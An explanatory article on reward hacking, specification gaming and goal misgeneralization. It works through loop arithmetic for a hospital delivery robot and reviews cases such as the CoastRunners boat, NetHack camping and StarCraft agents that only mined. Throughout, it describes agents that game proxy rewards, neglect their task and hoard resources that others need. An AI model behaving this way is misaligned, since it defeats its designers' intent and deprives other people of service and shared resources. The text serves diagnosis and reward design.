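# Algorithmic hoarding and secondary-reward capture: when an agent pursues resources or side rewards instead of its task

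## What the failure is and how its three causes differ

Algorithmic hoarding occurs when an automated agent gathers or keeps more of a resource than its task requires. In secondary-reward capture, a related failure, a reward that designers meant only as an aid comes to govern the agent's behavior at the expense of its task. In both cases, the task is done late or not at all. The failure is easy to miss because the agent can look busy and competent throughout.

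*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of this pattern in a small computer game. An agent moved around a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Shields earned no points, but when a monster ran into an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both vanished. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After about 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Over the whole run it took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, though it still ate some apples.

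### The basic vocabulary

An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another: a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that can call tools. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. In reinforcement learning the agent receives a number at each step, the reward, and training makes actions more likely when higher return follows them. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

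return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an apple eaten now counts as 1 and an apple eaten 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37. A detour for shields therefore has a price even if the agent gets round to the apples in the end.

The primary task is what people want the agent to do. It is rarely possible to measure this directly, so designers train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable substitute. A side reward is a reward for anything other than completing the primary task, such as collecting an item, writing in a pleasing style or calling a tool. Designers often add side rewards deliberately because the agent succeeds at the primary task too rarely to learn from success alone. Researchers call this reward shaping.

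A side activity's higher reward explains why training reinforced it, but does not show that the trained agent seeks reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which deals with training methods that adjust the policy directly, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent might spend whole runs on a rewarded side activity and still not meet that definition, if training had made the activity a habit.

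### How the names relate to established terms

"Algorithmic hoarding" and "secondary-reward capture" are descriptive names. One web search and one preprint search for each phrase found no paper that uses it as a technical term, though such a limited check could have missed one. The closest related term comes from economics. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), which studies artificial currencies that members of a system use to pay each other for services, includes "hoarders" as a type of participant. Their behavior seems odd from the designer's point of view, and the paper allows that they may be irrational or may just have a different utility function, meaning they value things differently.

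The established terms are broader. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early definition of reward hacking, in which the designer's objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats its purpose. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The paper distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the objective ignores something that would be harmful to change, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way across the room. An agent that does its job well but empties a shared store in the process is more like the robot that knocks over the vase.

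*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the term its standard definition, behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The researchers had collected around 60 examples by then, and they use the term broadly. It covers exploiting badly designed shaping rewards (a boat circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing its race), exploiting simulator bugs, and tampering with the reward itself.

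Researchers use "reward hacking" and related terms inconsistently. Leike and colleagues use reward hacking as the umbrella term for reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses "gaming" in its title but "reward hacking" in its text. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. They sort cases by whether the reward was flawed or the environment was too loosely constrained, and they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

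Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues previously called this "objective robustness failure" but adopted the newer name in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to avoid having two terms for one thing. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from specification gaming, in which some of the feedback is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but there is too little of it to rule out the unintended goal.

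That distinction is not entirely clear-cut. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so by their definition the shield collector's failure could be blamed on a specification with episodes that were too short. The narrower definition, which excludes the training environment, is more useful to someone repairing an agent because it separates faults in the reward from faults in the training conditions.

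### Three ways to end up with the same behaviour

Sometimes the side activity actually yields more reward than the task. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress towards the amulet. The same collection describes a Pokémon-playing agent that received a reward for each new screen it saw. It stayed near some animated water and flowers in the starting town, where the animation kept producing "new" screens with no effort.

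The shield collector had learned to value a means, and had no such reward to chase. In 25-step episodes, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" led to much the same behaviour and did well, and training settled somewhere between the two. The agent did eat apples and get points for them, but this did not give it enough information to tell the two apart. Langosco and colleagues report a similar agent that went out of its way to collect keys when it had no chests to open with them. They suggest that a means is often easier to learn than the end because it turns up more often or depends on simpler features.

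This can happen to a language model trained without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer prompts for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still prompted for the value of 6 before answering. It had learned to request information first, even when none was needed.

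In the remaining case, nothing has gone wrong with the reward or the learning, and extra resources raise the chance of success. A shield, for example, has instrumental value while a monster is near, because it helps the agent obtain something else. This becomes a problem when the resource is scarce and the reward counts only the task. Suppose an agent must finish a calculation by a deadline and reserves forty machines where ten would nearly always be enough. The other thirty make a late finish slightly less likely, and the reward doesn't account for the people waiting for a machine. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that an objective covering one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

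### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What an observer sees | Test that tells it from the other two | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side reward pays better than the task | The task goes undone while the training reward stays high | Set the task reward to zero and work out the best policy for what is left: it still gathers | Correct, shrink or remove the side reward |
| The agent learned to value a means | The agent gathers skilfully in new conditions and neglects a task it is able to do | Score the gathering runs with the training reward: they earn less than simply doing the task | Train in situations where the means and the task come apart |
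| Extra resources help with the task | The task gets done, perhaps better than before, and others go short | Cap the stock and measure success at the task: it falls | Put the cost to others into the objective, or limit what the agent can take |

The zero-reward test adapts a definition from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). It sets the task reward to zero everywhere, leaving only the side reward, and checks whether a default course of action, such as doing nothing, is still the best policy. If it isn't, the side reward creates what the paper calls an interference incentive, a reason to act that has nothing to do with the task. The paper applied its definition to a side reward for keeping future tasks achievable, which sounds harmless, and found an interference incentive for most distributions of future tasks.

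For this test, the designer has to recompute or retrain the policy, because an agent with a fixed policy will behave the same way even if the reward changes. Also, a side reward that pulls the agent away when it is the only reward available may be too small to affect the agent's behavior once the task reward is restored.

An easier test is to score the runs on the reward that trained the agent. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. The high-scoring NetHack campers fit the first description, and the shield collector fits the second because it lost points it could have had. But an agent can also score poorly because it is incompetent. When Shah and colleagues flipped a different agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near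 the edge of its map and pursued no recognizable goal. Leike and colleagues add that an agent with a correct reward may still miss the best policy because it explored too little. So it helps to check first whether the agent can do the task at all. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to perform the task well.

Capping the agent's stock can give different results at different moments of one run. Removing its shields while monsters roam loses it points, but removing them afterwards has no effect on its score. Because the same pickup was useful at step 10 and pointless at step 150, a test that averages over whole runs may fail to distinguish two causes. Causes can also combine, since an agent whose training included a reward for pickups may keep collecting them in conditions where they no longer help. Both the reward and the training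 conditions then need fixing.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The shield collector's reward was already correct. The agent gained reward for apples, lost it for unshielded collisions, and got none for shields. A designer could add a penalty for each shield, but it would also apply while monsters were present, when taking a shield is the right move, and the agent might learn to go unprotected. Shah and colleagues fixed the behavior by changing the training conditions and leaving the reward alone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered stretches without monsters and behaved almost identically to the agent trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random.

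The opposite mistake, varying the training when the fault is in what the reward counts, is just as easy to make. More varied training is a poor fix for the agents that camp in NetHack, because the game already generates new dungeons and camping earns score in all of them. Fixing the reward can take only a small change. The Pokémon agent's developer raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen, so the flowers stopped earning reward and the agent explored the rest of the map.

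When extra resources help with the task, even a reward that measures the task perfectly favours gathering them, and broader training tends to produce an agent that gathers well in more settings. The designer instead has to penalise the agent for acquiring the resource or limit how much of it the agent can reach.

How often each cause occurs in practice is unknown. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but give little idea of how likely it is.

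### Hoarding and prudent saving

A large stock is not by itself a sign of failure. In the monster game, each shield removes one monster, so another shield is useful while the agent has fewer shields than there are monsters left. After that, collecting shields only uses up steps that the agent could have used to collect apples. Few real tasks have such a sharp cut-off. Usually each extra unit helps a little less than the one before, and collecting more is justified only if it improves the service enough to outweigh the drawbacks, including those for other people.

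Write V for the value of the completed service, p(n) for the chance of completing it with n units in stock, c for the cost of one more unit to the agent's owner and e for its cost to everyone else. One more unit is prudent saving if

V × [p(n+1) − p(n)] > c + e

and hoarding if the inequality runs the other way. Say the service is worth 100 and another machine lifts the chance of success from 95% to 97%. The gain is 2. If the machine costs the owner 0.5 and sets somebody else's work back by 5, taking it is hoarding, even though it helps. An agent whose reward counts success alone would take it.

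Future tasks complicate the calculation, since a resource that is idle today may save work next week. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares the work of acquiring a resource and the burden of storing it with the later work it saves, over a whole sequence of tasks. The most efficient plan for the present task can be less efficient over the sequence, so a designer who judges an agent on one task may mistake useful saving for hoarding.

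A stock that was once worth keeping can also become a net loss. Suppose a stored component saves one unit of work at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and storing it takes 0.05 units of work per stage. After H stages the total saving is 1 + ⌊log₂ H⌋ units, which grows very slowly, while the work of storage grows in proportion to H. Keeping the component is still worthwhile after 128 stages (8 units saved, 6.4 used) but is a loss after 200 (8 saved, 10 used). An agent that can manage without the component may then do better to discard it and do some extra work on the rare occasions when it would have helped.

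## Working out whether a side reward beats the task

A side reward worth more than the task is the easiest of the three causes to check for, because the check needs only arithmetic and can be done before training. It compares the return of an agent that does the task with the return of an agent that keeps collecting the side reward instead.

1. List everything that adds to or subtracts from the reward, including bonuses that look too small to matter, and note what ends a run.
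2. Find every loop, meaning a sequence of actions that collects a reward and leaves the agent able to collect it again.
3. Compute the return of repeating each loop for as long as the run allows, the return of doing the job, and the return of plans that mix the two.
4. Treat the side reward as an unknown and solve for the value at which the preference flips.

If a loop takes m steps and pays r at the end of each round, repeating it forever is worth

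r × (γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + γ³ᵐ + …) = r × γᵐ / (1 − γᵐ)

A task that pays R after n steps and then ends the run is worth R × γⁿ. The preference flips where the two are equal, at

r = R × γⁿ × (1 − γᵐ) / γᵐ

### A hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward 20 steps away. It gets a reward of 10 for the delivery, which ends the episode. Its designers worry that its battery will run out, so they also give it a reward of 1 for each top-up. The charger is in the pharmacy and a top-up takes 4 steps, but the battery would last the trip without one. The discount factor is 0.99 per step.

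Delivering straight away is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. Topping up forever, with a reward of 1 each time, is worth 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 24.4, so the best policy never delivers. Delivering becomes the better choice only when the reward per top-up falls below 8.2 / 24.4, or about 0.34. A designer who assumed that a tenth of the delivery reward was a safe size for a hint would therefore set it about three times too high.

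Mixed plans turn out not to matter here. If the robot tops up k times and then delivers, its return is

(1 − γ⁴ᵏ) × 24.4 + γ⁴ᵏ × 8.2

which is a weighted average of the two pure plans and so can't beat the better one. When runs have no time limit and the ward stays 20 steps away, the two extremes are enough.

The answer depends heavily on what happens after a delivery. If a new order is always waiting and each delivery takes 20 steps, serving is worth 8.2 / (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 44.9, which beats topping up. Topping up now wins only if each top-up is worth more than about 1.84. The individual rewards are the same as before, but in the original version the robot lost all its future top-ups when it finished the job.

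If a run ends on delivery, raising the discount factor to make a distant delivery count for more makes endless topping up even more attractive. With γ at 0.999, the delivery is worth 9.8 and endless topping up about 249, so topping up wins whenever each top-up pays more than about 0.04. If orders keep coming, a high discount factor is harmless, because the agent is then roughly comparing rewards per step, and 10 every 20 steps for deliveries is more than 1 every 4 for top-ups.

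Heavy discounting has its own danger, and it doesn't need a side reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, where the agent pays costs until it reaches the last one. The best plan goes in a cycle and never arrives if

1/(1 − α) < 1 + 2α + 3α² + 4α³ + 5α⁴

where α is the discount factor. The left side is the discounted cost of paying 1 at every step forever, and the right side is the cost of five steps that get steadily dearer. The inequality holds for any α between 0 and about 0.916. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and the cycle costs infinitely much, so the trip wins easily.

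The best plan changes again if the robot works a fixed shift. Suppose the shift lasts 100 steps with no discounting, and the robot has one delivery to make, which still ends the run. Delivering at once earns 10, and topping up for the whole shift earns 25. The best plan is to top up 20 times and then deliver at the end of the shift, which earns 30. A report that records only whether the medicine was delivered would show nothing wrong, although it arrived at step 100 when it could have arrived at step 20.

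| Setting | Deliver promptly | Only top up | Best plan with top-ups at 1 | Top-up reward at which the preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at delivery, γ = 0.99 | 8.2 | 24.4 | Top up forever | 0.34 |
| New order after each delivery, γ = 0.99 | 44.9 | 24.4 | Keep delivering | 1.84 |
| 100-step shift, one delivery, no discounting | 10 | 25 | 20 top-ups, then deliver (30) | 0 for delay; 2 for not delivering at all |

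In the fixed shift, any positive top-up reward makes delay worthwhile, because the robot loses no reward by waiting. Shrinking the side reward to 0.01 would leave the best plan just as late. The designer has to make lateness reduce the total reward, or stop rewarding top-ups that the robot doesn't need.

A well-known way to remove the gain from looping is to reward the agent only for the change in a fixed measure of progress, known as a potential. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that only progress rewards of this form sum to zero around every closed loop. A fixed reward for each top-up does not have this form, so the agent can collect it again each time it repeats the loop.

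### The same checks on published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar arithmetic to rewards that researchers had used to train simulated self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 of them closely. For each reward, they tried to compare the returns of two drives. One goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other the car never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave a higher return for the drive that ended in a crash.

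The other two got the order right but failed a harder test, which applies when one option is certain and the other is a gamble. Take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C, and write G for the return of each. The reward is indifferent between playing safe and gambling when the gamble succeeds with probability p, where

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Knox and colleagues took the crash as A, staying parked as B and a successful trip as C, and converted p into kilometres per collision. All nine rewards favoured driving over staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The strictest of the nine would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

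The test also helps with the hospital robot. Suppose its designers cut the top-up reward to 0.2, well below the 0.34 they had calculated for endless runs, and then put the robot on 100-step shifts. Delivering at once earns 10. Waiting for 20 top-ups earns 14 if the delivery then succeeds and 4 if something blocks the corridor. The two options are equal when the later delivery's chance of success, p, is 0.6. The reward therefore favours waiting even when the chance of missing the delivery is just under 40%, a risk few hospitals would accept for a fuller battery.

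These checks work on complete runs, so they can also help after training, when someone notices odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the behaviour, making the smallest change that removes the behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. This seems a sensible way to catch loops that take up only a little of the agent's run.

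They calculated returns without discounting, even though nearly all the papers used discounting in training. That is a defensible way to judge which behavior the reward favors. But the discount factor can reverse a preference, as the robot example shows, so a designer should calculate the return twice, once as people would judge the run and once with the training settings.

Fixing the reward whenever the agent misbehaves, instead of doing this analysis first, can leave loops undiscovered. For eight publications, the authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that this tuning removed any spectacular loops, which would explain why they found none in the driving papers. Tuning may also fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and an agent trained for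 longer can still find a loop that it missed in a short trial.

### Two early cases from games

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where nobody did the calculation first. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

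The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. According to the post, the loop also scored more than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. This second comparison is needed to show that looping beats the best possible race, since the human players may have been playing badly.

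The fault can be read in two ways, which call for different repairs. If the targets were a shaping reward, as Krakovna and colleagues classed them for DeepMind (2020), the agent was also rewarded for finishing, and the targets were worth too much by comparison. In OpenAI's account, the score came entirely from the targets. If so, halving the value of every target would have changed nothing, because it would have halved the return from both looping and racing. The designers would have had to add a reward for finishing.

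The second case has more experimental detail but is harder to interpret. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which a player gathers minerals and gas, builds an army and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. They tried two rewards. The first was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change in the game's built-in score, which counts the player's current resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises this score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Neither spending minerals on an army nor winning the game changes it.

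The researchers compared three neural network designs. For each design, they ran 100 experiments with different training settings, each lasting 600 million steps. The opponent was the game's easiest built-in computer player, and a match that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie.

Agents trained on the score settled on trivial strategies that kept their workers mining. Most left the initial mining going and built nothing further, and none won a game. This looks like a clear example of a side reward displacing the task, since gathering minerals is only a means of building an army.

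The agents trained on winning and losing didn't win a game either. The most successful one avoided defeat by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until time ran out. So although training on the score can explain why the other agents mined, it can't be the whole reason they failed to win.

The mining agents also weren't particularly good at mining. In a smaller test game that rewarded only the total resources collected, the best network averaged 3,978 and a top-ranked human player averaged 7,566. Only the best agent in that game learned to increase its income by building and using more workers. So leaving the first few workers alone was probably far from the best policy even for the score. The agents had found an easy way to get reward and kept doing it. A designer who compared the best possible returns would learn that the score gives no credit for winning, but would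 not have predicted this particular behaviour.

Both cases are old and don't show what current systems can do. Dharna and colleagues count AlphaStar, a 2019 system, among those that became proficient at StarCraft II. They also find that newer, more capable models still exploit flawed rewards. A language model trained on several reward signals is harder to check by hand, because nobody can list all its loops.

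### Why almost every proxy can mislead

The flip point concerns the best policy, but training moves through a series of mediocre policies first, and a proxy reward can push it in the wrong direction at that stage. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this can be ruled out entirely.

Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

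J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy value but lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still give the same value to two policies that differ in true value.

The hospital robot shows how strict this is. Suppose runs are again endless with γ at 0.99, and the true reward is 10 for a delivery and nothing for a top-up. If the proxy also gives 0.2 for each top-up, its best policy is still to deliver at once. A robot that dawdles for 60 steps before delivering has a return of 10 × 0.99⁸⁰, about 4.5, on both the true reward and the proxy. A robot that tops up forever gets 0.2 × 24.4, about 4.9, from the proxy and nothing from the true reward. If training moves the robot from dawdling to topping up, the proxy return rises and the patients stop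 getting their medicine. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though its best policy is correct.

Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is nearly universal, and the reason is that return is linear in visit counts. A visit count is the expected number of times that a policy takes a given action in a given situation, with later times discounted. The return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of reward multiplied by visit count:

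J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

where s is the situation, a the action, R the reward and F the visit count under π. Twice as many visits to the charger contribute twice as much return. There is no built-in point at which further visits stop counting.

We can picture each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function corresponds to a direction on the map, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in that direction. Suppose the true reward measures how far north a point is and the proxy measures how far north-east. Most moves raise both or lower both, but moving two paces east and one pace south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. As long as the agent can make small changes to its policy in every direction, it can always make a move like this, unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction or one of them gives every policy the same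 return.

By the paper's first theorem, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, on the grounds that good training will discard the rest. It also applies if the designer considers only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, with a little randomness for exploration. Both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction, which is why restricting the policies in these ways doesn't help.

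The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies (those with no randomness) in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. If at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of it and that ranks some policies above others. Among infinite sets that have no room for small changes in every direction, some also allow such a proxy and others don't.

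The guarantee is only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one a designer has in mind may still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, since cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can ignore differences in value depends on their size. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, paying 1 for each is unhackable, but if the last is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable.

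If the delivery robot's shortlist of policies contains only "deliver at once" and "top up forever", a reward of 0.2 per top-up is unhackable and a reward of 1 is hackable. Adding the dawdling policy to the list makes the 0.2 reward hackable too. The guarantee covers only the policies on the list, and training a neural network can produce policies that aren't on it. The guarantee is more useful when a designer is choosing between a few finished policies by proxy score.

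Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a single reversed pair of policies, however small the loss and even if those policies would never arise in training. They suggest counting a reversal only when the true loss exceeds some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to occur in training. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. A designer might add a few mediocre policies, such as idling, dawdling and partial service, to the comparison of returns. This takes little work and would have revealed the problem with the dawdling robot.

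### Duties that nobody measures

So far the delivery has always had its own reward. But an important part of the job often has no reward, because nobody knows how to measure it. Economists have studied this problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and clear writing.

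In the model, a worker divides effort between two activities and an employer can measure only the first. Let B₁ and B₂ be what a little more effort on each activity is worth to the employer. Let C₁₂ be how much extra effort on one activity raises the cost to the worker of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ how fast the cost of the second activity rises on its own. If measurement of the first activity is exact and the worker does some of each, the best rate of pay for it is

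B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Suppose an extra unit of test preparation is worth 4, an extra unit of work on curiosity is worth 6, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best reward rate for test scores is then 1, because each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of work on curiosity, which is worth 3. If a unit of work on curiosity is worth 8, the best rate is zero, even if the tests have no measurement error. When the two activities help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises above 4.

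Their best-known result is more extreme. If a job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and each unit of effort spent on one part is taken from the other, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are annoying. To earn the bonus, the builder would rush the details that nobody can write into a contract.

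The result also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks because they don't mind how it is divided. This is plausible for a builder but false for a robot that learns from scratch, since a constant reward gives training nothing to reinforce. It may be partly true of a language model, which has habits from earlier training. For the delivery robot, the result suggests only that the top-up reward should be lower the more each top-up displaces something the designers care about but can't measure. The reward may have to be zero.

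Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry this model over to AI agents and draw a much stronger conclusion: that reward hacking is a structural feature of any optimized agent and no engineering fix can remove it. In their version an agent splits a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its output, and evaluation covers K of them. Quality i has a true value wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if the weights were

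λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured qualities, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the rest

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives. The remaining share comes from having taken on the designer's real aims. The unmeasured qualities always have the lowest weight relative to their value, so the agent gives them no more effort than it ideally should, and usually less. The total value of the work falls short of the best possible.

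That result follows from the assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. It requires all effort to come out of one shared budget. If the hospital robot could charge while it moved, charging would take nothing away from delivery. It also requires that effort on one quality do nothing for the others, whereas checking a route carefully may make a delivery both faster and safer. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps weaken the effect, but argue that some of it remains as long as the overlap is imperfect.

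The least convincing assumption is that the part of the agent's behaviour not driven by evaluation has exactly the right priorities. The assumption is false for an agent that has learned to value shields for their own sake. It also has the odd consequence that the agent divides its effort perfectly when the evaluation measures nothing, because every weight is then (1 − λ)wᵢ and the proportions are all correct.

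This casts doubt on the paper's second main claim, that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. Wang and Huang argue that each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of qualities to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They conclude that evaluation can't keep up and the fraction of qualities measured shrinks towards zero. That may well be right, but they then infer that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, which doesn't follow from their model.

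In a small example, there are ten equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is 0.5, and the reward weights match the true values. The agent loses 1.2% of the best possible value when nine qualities are measured, 5.7% when three are, 3.5% when one is, and nothing when none are. If one quality in a hundred is measured, it loses 0.5%. In this model, distortion comes from measuring some qualities and not others, and it fades when nearly all of them are unmeasured. A higher λ increases every loss except the one at zero. Real agents with many tools may still get worse, but the cause would have to be something outside the model, such as poor priorities of their own.

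Wang and Huang also treat an evaluation that gives a single overall score as covering just one quality. But incentives depend on which qualities affect the score, so a single number that added up all the qualities in their true proportions would cause no distortion. Such a number is hard to build, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that it can contain very little error before it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

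The most practical part of the paper is an index that a designer can calculate before deployment: λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a measured quality and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang take a value above 1 as a sign that the agent will put too much effort into that quality. This can be wrong when there are several rewards. For example, if three equally valuable qualities have reward weights of 1.2, 10 and 0, again with square roots and a λ of 0.5, the first has an index of 1.1 but gets only 4% of the effort, when it should get a third. The second gets about 95%. It is safer to compare the indices and look for one that is much higher than the rest. The paper has no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality of whatever the evaluation leaves out.

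## Adding helper rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding only the finished task avoids side rewards, but success may be too rare to learn from, as in NetHack. Suppose the untrained hospital robot picks at random between two directions at each of its 20 steps, and one wrong turn ends the attempt. It would need about a million attempts to make its first delivery, and every attempt before that would earn zero reward.

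*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of an agent told to make a cup of coffee. To get its reward, the agent has to turn on the coffee maker along the way, a step that may be hard and brings no reward of its own. Language models are often in the same position. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the reward is typically zero until the model finishes its answer, when it receives a single score, such as whether the answer was correct.

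Waiting for such a reward can still be worth it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with a punishment for falling over as its only feedback. In the run she illustrates, none of the first 151 rides got further than 7 metres, and agents fell about 500 times on average before they learned to balance. Randløv partly blames the sparse feedback for the slow learning, but she also sees an advantage in it, because the trainer needs to know only which outcomes are good, not how to reach them. She cites a backgammon program that trained on more than a million games against itself and learned to play one opening differently from the experts. Later analysis showed that the program's way was better. A side reward for playing the opening as experts did would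 have discouraged the program from finding it.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their description of this in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

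Later accounts often get this wrong. Mirchandani and colleagues put the circles around the goal, as does *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the circling to a bonus for balancing. The cause matters because it affects the repair. A balancing bonus might only need to be smaller, but Randløv and Alstrøm describe a one-sided reward, which gave credit for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away. On any circle, a rider approaches a distant goal for half the lap and moves away for the other half. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 50 metres would earn credit for 100 metres of progress. For a goal a kilometre away, ten laps would earn as much as the whole journey.

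*Specification Gaming Examples* credits a similar case to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A soccer robot received a side reward for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it to touch it as often as possible.

A robot may no longer need that kind of helper reward. *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents trained in simulation learned to search for the ball, scramble for it and block shots from the reward for the soccer task, without any reward term for finding the ball. So it's worth checking whether an agent needs a side reward before designing one, even if an older system needed it.

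### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

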